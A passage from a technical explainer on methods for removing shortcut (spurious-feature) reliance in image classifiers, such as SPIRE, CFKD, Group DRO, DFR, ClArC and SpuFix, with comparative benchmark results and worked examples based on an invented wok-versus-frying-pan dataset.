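| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
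| Neither | 90 | 0 | 90 |

SPIRE makes half of the 80 new racket-only pictures by covering people with a grey patch, and half by pasting rackets into pictures that had neither object. It makes the person-only pictures in the same way, by covering rackets and pasting in people. Grey patches therefore appear equally often with and without a racket, so they can't become a shortcut. An earlier method covered one of the two objects at random. On the same 200 pictures, it would produce 90 pictures with both objects, 55 with only a person, 55 with only a racket and 110 with neither. A racket would still be almost twice as likely in pictures with a person as in pictures without one.

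Plumb and colleagues then searched about 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO and found 29 in which covering one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. In one pair, a cat made the network less likely to detect a tie. In another, the network relied on people to detect toothbrushes. A table of counts would not have suggested a problem with this pair, because people were no more common in pictures with a toothbrush (54%) than in the collection as a whole.

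The correction had a modest overall effect on the 29 pairs. Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, which is higher when a network ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. Average precision rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on test pictures weighted so that the spurious object did not help, and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the ordinary test set. On UnRel, a separate collection of pictures of objects in unusual combinations, it rose from 38.9 to 41.3.

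Correcting a single strong shortcut gave a much larger improvement. In a task that separated runways from streets, covering the aeroplanes changed half of the runway predictions. SPIRE raised average precision on the balanced test from 48.9 to 83.2 and lowered it by about 2 points on the original test.

SPIRE normally needs an outline of every object it adds or removes, and few datasets include these outlines. It also helped when software found the objects automatically, in a test on skin pictures with coloured stickers. But the dataset had so few malignant lesions with stickers that the test had to use edited pictures.

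### Why masking the food does not teach the shape of the pan

Covering the racket in a picture changes its class from "racket" to "no racket", but covering part of a picture of a wok doesn't make it a picture of a frying pan. When covering an object can't change the class, SPIRE removes the spurious object from every picture that has it and adds it to every picture that doesn't. In the invented dataset, each class would then have 1,000 pictures with noodles and 1,000 without.

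The noodles no longer predict the label, but the grey patches do. Of the 850 pictures with a patch, 800 show woks, so a patch predicts "wok" exactly as well as noodles did before. The pasted noodles could also be a cue, because 950 of the 1,150 pictures that have them show frying pans. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that the patches preserve the old correlation. Their runway classifier improved anyway, so this problem doesn't always make the correction fail.

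The outline of the patch can also reveal what it covers. Neuhaus and colleagues note that masking only an object leaves its shape visible, while a box large enough to hide the shape can cover much of the picture. For example, a patch cut along the edge of the noodles would still have the rounded outline of food in a wok.

Even a perfect edit removes only one cue. A network that can no longer use noodles to recognize a wok might use its curved wall, but it might equally use the gas flame, the steam or the type of handle, whichever is easiest to learn. To learn shape, the network needs pictures in which the other cues don't separate the classes, such as pictures of woks and frying pans in the same kitchens with the same contents.

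### True and false counterfactuals

Masks and outlines require someone to know what the shortcut is. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses the classifier's own counterfactual images to reveal the shortcut, then uses those images for training. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* for a classifier of rat ovarian follicles, the small sacs that hold egg cells. Biologists tell growing follicles from the earlier "primordial" ones by the layers of granulosa cells around the egg. LRP heatmaps didn't reveal what the classifier was using, but counterfactual images showed that it was using size, because enlarging a primordial follicle was enough for it to be classified as growing.

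A counterfactual is false if it changes the classifier's label but not the true one, and true if it changes both. The enlarged follicle is a false counterfactual because it has no additional granulosa cells. Despite their name, false counterfactuals are the useful kind for correcting a shortcut.

The algorithm works as follows, with the classifier as the "student" and a person or a more reliable model as the "teacher".

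1. For each training picture, software makes a counterfactual that the student gives a different label. A full wok loses its noodles, and the student's answer changes from "wok" to "frying pan".
2. The teacher compares the two pictures. The pan still has its curved wall, so this is a false counterfactual.
3. The software adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label, "wok". The training set now has one more empty wok.
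4. Developers retrain the student on the enlarged set.
5. The software makes new counterfactuals from validation pictures, and the teacher judges those too. The share that the teacher accepts as true is called the feedback accuracy.
6. The process repeats, and the developers keep the version of the student with the highest feedback accuracy.

Feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals the teacher accepts, replaces ordinary validation accuracy, which would be higher for a student that uses the shortcut. If the teacher accepts 30 of 100 counterfactuals in the first round and 80 in the third, the student's answers are changing for the right reason more often.

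The 2023 version also added true counterfactuals, with their new labels. The later version, in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), adds only the false ones. Delzer and Bender explain that true counterfactuals mostly belong to groups that are already large. For a student that relies on noodles, a true counterfactual of a full wok would usually have to flatten the pan and remove the noodles, producing an empty frying pan. The invented dataset already has 950 of those.

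CFKD needs no labels for the shortcut and works even when a group has no pictures. But the teacher must judge every counterfactual, which can mean thousands of pictures. For large experiments, the researchers mostly used an "oracle" as the teacher, a network trained on data without the artificial shortcut. They acknowledge in the 2023 work that a developer who had such data should simply train on it, so results with an oracle show what CFKD can do with very good feedback.

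CFKD needs both good feedback and good counterfactuals. In a test on synthetic squares, the student's accuracy fell to chance when the teacher accepted and rejected pictures at random, so the benefit doesn't come merely from having more pictures. On tissue slides where the hospital was the shortcut, CFKD with counterfactuals from SCE raised average accuracy across the four groups from 55.3% to 78.7%. With counterfactuals from ACE, DiME or FastDiME instead, accuracy stayed the same or fell.

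A wok classifier could also be hard to correct if the image generator was trained on hardly any images of empty woks, because the generator may draw a poor one or put some food back. The method handles one change of label at a time, so Delzer and Bender expect it to become impractical with many classes.

### Penalising reliance on marked regions

The next two methods leave the pictures alone and change what training minimises. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty whenever the network's output is sensitive to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant:

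loss = Σₙ −log p(correct label of picture n) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × gₙ_d)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first part is the usual cross-entropy. In the second, Aₙ_d is 1 if pixel value d of picture n is marked irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and gₙ_d is the gradient of the summed log probabilities of all labels with respect to that value. The last part is a common penalty on large weights θ. If the gradient at a noodle pixel is 0.05 and λ₁ is 1,000, that pixel adds 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 to the loss. The same gradient on the wall of the wok adds nothing because the wall isn't marked irrelevant.

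Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the wall as well, because a network that is already confident should have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be. The penalty therefore discourages the use of one cue but does not specify which cue should replace it.

One test of the method used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square revealed the digit, while in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without squares.

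λ₁ is hard to choose because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large. If λ₁ is much higher, the network ignores the labels and predicts at chance level.

Making the masks takes the most effort, although a developer may not need one for every picture. In a test on tiny synthetic images with two possible rules, masks for 50 images (0.2% of the dataset) were enough to switch the network to the other rule when every training step included some of them. The network had only one other rule to switch to in that test, whereas a kitchen photograph has many.

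When nobody knows which pixels to mark, the software can mark those with the largest gradients and train a second network that avoids them. Repeating this produces several networks that rely on different features, and an expert picks the most sensible one. For the digits, the second network avoided the squares, but the network from the last round again relied on them somewhat.

The penalty applies to a region of the image, so it can't separate colour from shape where the two overlap, and there is no region to mark if the shortcut is a follicle's size. A small gradient shows only that tiny changes to the noodles have little effect, and removing them might still change the label. Anders and colleagues warn more generally that a network can produce a different attribution map while making the same predictions, so correcting the map doesn't guarantee that the network has stopped using the shortcut.

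### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) needs no masks. It replaces the average loss over all pictures with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ −log p(correct label of picture i), summed over the n_g pictures in group g

In the invented table, the noodle rule has an average loss of 0.36. A rule that uses only shape, is right 90% of the time in every group and assigns 90% probability to its answers has an average loss of 0.33, so ordinary training favors it only slightly. The difference is much larger in the noodle rule's worst group, frying pans with noodles, where the noodle rule has a loss of 2.83 and the shape rule still has 0.33. In practice, the software gives each group a weight that grows while that group's loss is high, so it shifts between groups gradually rather than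 abruptly.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training picture, but not for the pictures the classifier sees later. It also fails if the network memorises its training set, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is almost nothing left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to tell blond hair from dark hair in the CelebA face photographs, where blond men are the smallest group. With standard settings, networks trained with either ordinary training or Group DRO labelled the training pictures almost perfectly, but got only 41.1% of the worst group's test pictures right.

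With early stopping, Group DRO reached 88.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect. The gain in worst-group accuracy came with a drop of about 3 points in average accuracy.

Even with Group DRO, a model tends to do worse on new pictures from a small group than on that group's training pictures. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. This term is four times as large for the 50 frying pans with noodles as for the 800 full woks, so training puts more emphasis on the small group. If a group has no pictures, Group DRO can't be applied and no other weighting can help.

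### Retraining the last layer

The remaining methods start from a finished network. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2023, assumes that the network has already learned to detect the curved wall and merely gives it too little weight. Suppose its last layer computes

score for "wok" = 3 × food + 1 × wall

If the developer retrains only this layer on a set in which food is equally common in both classes, the weight on food should shrink and the weight on the wall should grow. The earlier layers stay as they are, so this takes little computation. Wang and colleagues had some success with a related approach, retraining the last layer of ImageNet networks on the least typical pictures of each class.

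The balanced set needs group labels, and the smallest group limits its size. With four groups and only 50 pictures of frying pans with noodles, the set can have at most 200 pictures. If the developer also balances indoor and outdoor pictures, there are eight groups, and the 5 outdoor pictures of frying pans with noodles limit the set to 40. Delzer and Bender warn that so few pictures may not represent their groups. They also report that DFR works better when it uses pictures held back from the original training. A likely reason is that the network has memorised the pictures it was trained on.

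Reweighting can't help if the earlier layers never learned to detect the wall, or if they combine wall and food in a single feature. In either case, the developer would have to retrain more of the network or find more data.

### Projecting out a concept

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) removes the unwanted concept from the network's internal numbers. Anders and colleagues developed it for artefacts such as watermarks, which SpRAy can help find. The developer takes pictures with and without the concept and finds the direction v inside the network that separates them, as TCAV does. All the pictures should come from one class. If the pictures with food showed woks and those without showed frying pans, the direction would capture the type of pan as well as the food.

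The projective version, P-ClArC, then inserts an extra step into the network:

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here a is an image's activation vector, v is a unit vector, I is the identity matrix, and z is a reference point, usually the mean activation vector of images without the concept. The formula sets each image's component along v to that of z and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged.

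Suppose the network has two internal values, one for the wall and one for food. It scores "wok" as wall + food − 4, and a negative score means "frying pan". The direction for food is v = (0, 1). Empty woks average (3, 0), so projection sets every picture's food value to 0.

| Picture | Wall, food | Original score | Food set to 0 | Food set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full wok | 3, 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
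| Empty wok | 3, 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Frying pan with noodles | 1, 4 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Empty frying pan | 1, 0 | −3 | −3 | −1 |

The original network misclassifies the empty wok and the frying pan with noodles. Setting food to 0 corrects the frying pan, but it makes the full wok look like an empty one, which the network doesn't recognise. P-ClArC was meant for networks that already classify pictures without the artefact correctly, and by design it leaves their scores for those pictures unchanged. It can stop noodles from triggering "wok", but it can't by itself make the network recognise an empty wok.

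Anders and colleagues mention the average of all pictures in the class as an alternative reference point. If half the woks are full, that average has a food value of 2, and the network gets all four answers right. If 80% are full, as in the invented dataset, the average is 3.2, and the network labels everything "wok". Retraining the layers after the projection is more dependable, because they can then learn the boundary between the two walls.

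The example also assumes that the directions for food and wall are at right angles. If the estimated direction were v = (0.6, 0.8), and z were still (3, 0), the full wok would move from (3, 4) to about (1.1, 1.4), and the empty frying pan from (1, 0) to about (1.7, 1.0). The frying pan would then have a higher wall value than the wok.

ClArC has two other versions. The augmentative one, A-ClArC, uses the same formula but takes z from pictures with the artefact, so the projection adds the artefact instead of removing it. Developers then retrain the later layers, which can no longer use the artefact to tell the classes apart. RR-ClArC doesn't project anything. It adds a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues, but on sensitivity to the concept's direction instead of to marked pixels:

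loss = cross-entropy + λ × (gradient of the class scores · v)²

This can suppress features with no fixed place in the image, such as a colour cast, and the developer can switch it off for chosen classes. It still depends on an accurate v.

### When the same feature is legitimate for another class

A projection that gives every picture the same food value removes context for "wok", but it also removes the evidence the network needs to recognise "carbonara", where the food is the object. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes the same conflict in a classifier that might rely on striped hurdles to recognise horses. Suppressing stripes would make it harder to recognise a zebra.

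Reactive ClArC applies the projection only under certain conditions. The network first classifies the picture normally. If it predicts a class associated with the artefact, or a separate detector finds the artefact, or both, the picture goes through the later layers again with the concept removed. For example, the network could suppress the food concept when it first predicts "wok" but not when it predicts "carbonara".

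The test used photographs of skin lesions with plasters, ink markings and light reflections. The table shows accuracy on pictures without any of the three. The last column combines both conditions.

| Network | No correction | Projection on every picture | Conditional projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

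Projecting every picture did severe damage, even though these pictures had nothing to remove. One reason is that the concepts overlapped inside the network. Pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis, also activated the direction for reflections.

The conditional version avoided most of this damage, but it's less clear how much of the shortcut it removed. On pictures with an artefact, the share of LRP relevance on the artefact fell only from 9.1% to 8.6% for the ResNet-18, and projecting every picture lowered it only to 8.2%. A heatmap share is a rough measure, but Bareeva and colleagues also say that suppressing one direction may not be enough. The conditions can also fail when the network's first prediction is wrong. If it mislabels a plate of carbonara as "wok", the correction would suppress the food features needed to recognize the dish.

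### SpuFix: cutting one contribution to one class

SpuFix avoids the conflict between classes by changing only the score of the affected class. It builds on the neural PCA from Neuhaus and colleagues' audit of ImageNet, which splits a class score into contributions αₗ from different components. For a class k with a set Sₖ of components that people have marked as spurious, the corrected score is

new score for k = old score for k − Σ max(αₗ, 0), summed over the components in Sₖ

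In the earlier invented example, the "hot food" component contributed 7 of the full wok's score of 12. SpuFix would reduce the score to 5. Food could still contribute to "carbonara", which has its own score.

SpuFix removes only positive contributions. An image of a wok with neither noodles nor steam has a "hot food" contribution of about −5 and a total score of 0, and SpuFix changes neither value. It can therefore stop food from triggering "wok", but it can help the network recognise an empty wok only by lowering the scores of competing classes that also rely on spurious features.

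SpuFix needs no retraining and no labels beyond the 322 components already marked in the audit. To transfer it to a different classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network's features that rises and falls most closely with αₗ over the class's training pictures, then cut the positive contributions along that direction. The table shows the results on Spurious ImageNet, where 1 is a perfect score.

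| Network | Spurious ImageNet score | With SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The robust network improved most, which is unsurprising because the components came from it. Stronger networks improved only slightly but lost almost no accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues regard some of the robust network's extra errors as a good sign, because many test pictures of classes such as "puck" could be classified correctly only from the surroundings.

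The test is favourable to SpuFix because the researchers used the same components to choose the pictures in Spurious ImageNet and to correct the networks. It doesn't show whether SpuFix reduces reliance on spurious features that the audit missed.

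## Trials that compare corrections

Papers that introduce a correction usually compare it with only a few others, on different datasets and with different measures, so their results can't be combined into a ranking. Delzer and Bender therefore applied five methods to the same biased networks. Two don't involve explanations. DFR retrains the last layer on balanced groups, and Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss. The other three come from research on explanations. P-ClArC projects out the unwanted concept, RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds edited images that a teacher has judged.

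### Eight training images per minority group

The study used five datasets, each with two classes and one known shortcut.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | dark or bright square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | boldness of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | blond or not | gender |
| Camelyon17 | tissue with or without cancer | colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
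| Follicles | primordial or growing follicle | size |

Every dataset except Follicles came in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class 98% of the time. For example, 490 of the 500 smiling faces had a bold watermark and 490 of the 500 others had a faint one, which left two minority groups of 10 images each. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was evenly split in one class and 98% to 2% in the other, so it had only one minority group.

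Delzer and Bender put a fifth of the images into the validation set, so each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. They wanted to imitate medical projects, where data are often scarce. They used the Follicles dataset unchanged, with 1,507 images in total and 117 in its smallest group.

The validation images had the same bias as the training images. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network classified 99.0% of them correctly, but its accuracy on the worst group in the test set was 9.2%.

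### Results with true group labels

The main measure is average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies on test images. The table shows this percentage for the uncorrected networks, then the change in percentage points after each correction. A network that used only the shortcut would score 50% on a symmetric dataset, because it would get both large groups right and both small ones wrong.

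| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
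| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Mean | 64.7 | +4.2 | +6.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 | +19.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods generally did better and that CFKD was the most consistent. CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. It was also the only method that helped much on CelebA Blond, where the shortcut is a complicated mixture of facial features.

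The ranking of the methods is less clear on worst-group accuracy. Averaged over the nine datasets, it was 63.4% for CFKD, 60.5% for RR-ClArC, 48.4% for Group DRO, 47.9% for P-ClArC and 35.8% for DFR, compared with 22.3% without correction. P-ClArC's advantage over Group DRO disappears, and CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC shrinks to three points. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find out why, partly because only a specialist can judge whether an edited tissue image is still correct.

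The first conclusion also depends on which methods count as explanation-based. When the true group labels are available, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need no heatmaps, because they compute the direction of the unwanted concept from the labels. Their lead over DFR is therefore better evidence about how to use a few labelled images than about the value of explanations.

The test conditions also favoured some methods over others. DFR had no held-back images, so it had to reuse 32 training images, which in most cases the network had already memorised. On Follicles, however, it had 372 images, 81.6% of which the network classified correctly beforehand, and it came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct a finished one. CFKD had an advantage because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, but the other four methods had perfect group labels, which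 CFKD doesn't need.

### Results with SpRAy labels

Developers rarely have group labels, so the researchers repeated the trial with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The table shows average group accuracy with these labels and, in brackets, the change from the result with true labels. CFKD's results stay the same.

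| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 (0.0) | 64.2 (+2.9) | 76.1 (−2.5) | 86.8 (+7.2) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 (−5.1) | 76.8 (−0.3) | 76.2 (−9.0) | 90.4 (−2.0) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 (−3.5) | 59.6 (+3.3) | 64.6 (−1.3) | 57.0 (−11.7) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 (−4.3) | 77.0 (−4.0) | 76.5 (−5.0) | 75.8 (+0.7) |
| Follicles | 76.1 (−6.6) | 73.5 (−5.7) | 78.3 (+1.7) | 68.8 (−11.0) |

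SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for Squares but poor for some other minority groups. In CelebA Smiling, only 10 unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in this group, but only 6 belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers mostly drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They already knew which shortcut to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

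SpRAy may have found some real shortcuts that the trial counted as errors because it had no labels for them. In symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures, and in CelebA Blond it often grouped them by background colour. The bar appeared in only one class, so the network may have used it.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

Most of these methods have settings to tune on the validation set. When a minority group has two validation images, getting one more right raises average group accuracy by 12.5 points. On a symmetric dataset, a network that recognises half of each minority group has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four minority validation images right. If a developer tried 100 settings that each produced such a network, and the results were independent, about six would look perfect on the minority groups by luck.

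Delzer and Bender encountered this problem. On Follicles, the P-ClArC model they chose by validation accuracy scored 76.6% on the test set, while another way of computing the concept's direction would have given 81.1%. For RR-ClArC on the same dataset with SpRAy labels, choosing by validation accuracy was about as good as choosing at random. Group DRO has fewer settings to search, which probably made its results steadier.

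On Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet using them instead of the true labels lowered P-ClArC's score by 9 points on one version of the dataset and raised RR-ClArC's by 7 on the other. These changes give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance, so smaller differences between methods on a single dataset mean little. CFKD's lead is more credible because it recurs across several datasets.

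### Whether anyone else has tested CFKD

The study is not an independent test of CFKD, the method that performed best in it. Bender helped devise both CFKD and SCE, the program that makes CFKD's counterfactual images, and Delzer and Bender had both worked on the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues. The two papers report identical scores for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC on the four symmetric datasets and Follicles, so these five comparisons are not a second confirmation. All published tests of CFKD seem to come from the group that developed it.

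In the 2025 paper's control, adding pictures from the same kind of image generator without a teacher's feedback raised average group accuracy on symmetric Squares only from 51.1% to 54.9%, and didn't change it on Camelyon17. This suggests that CFKD's benefit comes from more than extra pictures. CFKD also worked on two datasets even when the minority groups were empty.

CFKD's advantage over DFR was smaller with a better starting network. On Camelyon17, CFKD beat DFR by 6.8 points when the researchers trained the network from scratch. When they started from UNI, a foundation model for tissue images, the lead was 2.3 points with fine-tuning and 1.6 points without it.

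Work outside the group gives some support to correction by editing. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested a different method that also trains on edited images. When software generated all the edits, the method beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, though it did better with exact edits.

Alavi also analyses what happens when a checker accepts an edit that has changed the object itself, so that the picture keeps a label that is now wrong. A CFKD teacher could make the same mistake by approving a wok that the editor has flattened into a frying pan. In a simplified linear model, the classifier gets every group right as long as the share of such errors stays below

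(p − q) / (2p − 1)

Here p is how often the core feature agrees with the label, and q is the probability that the uncorrected shortcuts are right when they all point to the same label. If p is 0.95 and one remaining shortcut is right 80% of the time, the limit is 0.15 / 0.9, or about 17%. With no shortcuts left, q is 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%.

The limit assumes that the training data contain some exceptions to every shortcut. In a simulation without exceptions, one wrongly accepted edit among 1,000 training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fitted that edit. Developers should check a sample of the accepted edits by hand, especially when the training set has few exceptions.

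### Benchmarks where ordinary training did as well

Special methods look less effective in larger benchmarks. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. In its hardest setting, no group labels were available, so methods that normally balance groups balanced the classes instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy for three methods on six of the datasets.

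| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet objects on new backgrounds | 76.8% | 76.4% | 74.4% |

The correction methods helped when a context was strongly linked to a class or when one class was much rarer than another. They helped little when some contexts were merely rare. When a context was missing from the training data, rebalancing did slightly worse on average than ordinary training. These results fit the distinction between shortcuts, where a model relies on an easier cue, and coverage gaps, where the training data lacks certain pictures.

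DFR had the highest average in this benchmark but the lowest in the trial by Delzer and Bender. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. The smallest group had 56 training images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA, compared with 8 in most of Delzer and Bender's datasets.

Tuning also differed between the trials. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings for every method, including ordinary training, and chose models by their accuracy on the worst class. The chosen models' worst-group accuracy was only 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, whereas choosing by overall accuracy left it 15.0 points below. Delzer and Bender chose their uncorrected networks by overall accuracy, so some of the improvement over ordinary training could come from a weak baseline.

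However, worst-class accuracy wouldn't have revealed reliance on the shortcut in their symmetric datasets, because a network that used only the shortcut would get 98% of each class right.

### Removing one shortcut can expose another

A correction can also make the network perform worse on some groups. Alavi analyses the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, where correcting one shortcut increases reliance on another. Li and colleagues documented this effect in 2023. In the simplified model, each cue adds to the score for the right class when it agrees with the label and subtracts from it when it doesn't. Suppose that shape contributes 2 points, noodles 3 and a gas flame 2.5, and that woks in the training set usually appear with both noodles and a flame. A positive total means the network recognises the wok.

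| Wok | Before correction | After removing reliance on noodles |
|---|---|---|
| Noodles, flame | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Noodles, no flame | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| No noodles, flame | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| No noodles, no flame | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Before the correction, the network recognised full woks on an electric hob because the noodles made up for the missing flame. Now that it no longer relies on the noodles, it gets these woks wrong, even though the flame counts for no more than before. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show this decline, because it was already zero for another group and is still zero. Removing reliance on the flame as well would leave every total at 2.

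In Alavi's simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy. The experiments with deep networks also showed the effect.

Similarly, *MiMu* (2025) reports that networks trained on ImageNet photographs with planted shortcuts relied more on a background cue than on a watermark. Networks trained with both shortcuts performed between those trained with only the background cue and those trained with only the watermark. Removing only the watermark from such a dataset could therefore leave a network that relies more on the background.

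### Why removing a useless feature can lower accuracy

Even when there is only one spurious feature, removing it can hurt. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give an example in which the target depends on two core features, a and b:

y = 2a + 2b

The spurious feature is s = a + αb, so it adds no information to a and b. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, which makes s = 1 and y = 2. Training minimizes the sum of the squared weights, subject to fitting this example.

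Without s, the model learns to predict 2a and ignores b, which doesn't vary in the training data. With s, it learns a + s, which equals 2a + αb. In a test case with a = b = 1, the right answer is 4, and the model without s predicts 2. If α is 1.5, the model with s predicts 3.5, so removing s makes the error larger. If α is −1, it predicts 1, so removing s makes the error smaller.

The spurious feature can stand in for a core feature that the training data don't cover. This helps some groups but not others. Khani and Liang prove that removing the spurious feature isn't always safe, even when the dataset is balanced. In their experiments, removal lowered average accuracy, but the effect on individual groups ranged from a 30% gain to a 7% loss. On CelebA, removing hair colour also made a lipstick classifier less robust to earrings. After additional training on unlabelled data, a model without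 the spurious feature had about the same average accuracy as the original.

### What to check after a repair

A developer should measure accuracy for each group before and after the repair. The worst group's accuracy matters most, but it can rise while accuracy in other groups falls. The test images also need to include cues that the repair did not target, such as the gas flame.

Group accuracies don't measure precision, which is how often a label is right when the classifier gives it. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. Suppose a kitchen has 50 woks and 950 frying pans. A classifier that recognises 60% of the woks and 99% of the frying pans labels about 40 pans "wok", and 30 of them are woks. A repaired version that recognises 90% of each labels 140 pans "wok", and 45 of them are woks. Worst-group accuracy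 rises from 60% to 90%, but the share of "wok" labels that are correct falls from about 75% to about 32%.

The next check separates the cue from the object. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) uses three test sets: one with each cue on its usual class, one with each cue on the opposite class, and one without cues. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) applies the same idea to chest X-rays with planted watermarks. If the network's accuracy differs greatly between the first two sets, it still relies on the cue. A network that guesses at random would score the same on both, so the set without cues is needed to show whether the network has learned anything else.

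For the wok classifier, the tests would include a picture of the food without either pan.

| Test picture | Correct result | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Noodles on a plate | not "wok" | noodles still trigger the label |
| Empty wok | "wok" | the network can't recognise the pan alone |
| Frying pan with noodles | "frying pan" | noodles still outweigh shape |
| Wok with noodles | "wok" | the repair has damaged a group that used to work |

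The test images should be new photographs, particularly if the repair used edited ones. A network trained on images of woks with the noodles painted out may have learned to recognise traces of the editing. It could then pass a test on images edited with the same software but fail on a photograph of a real empty wok.
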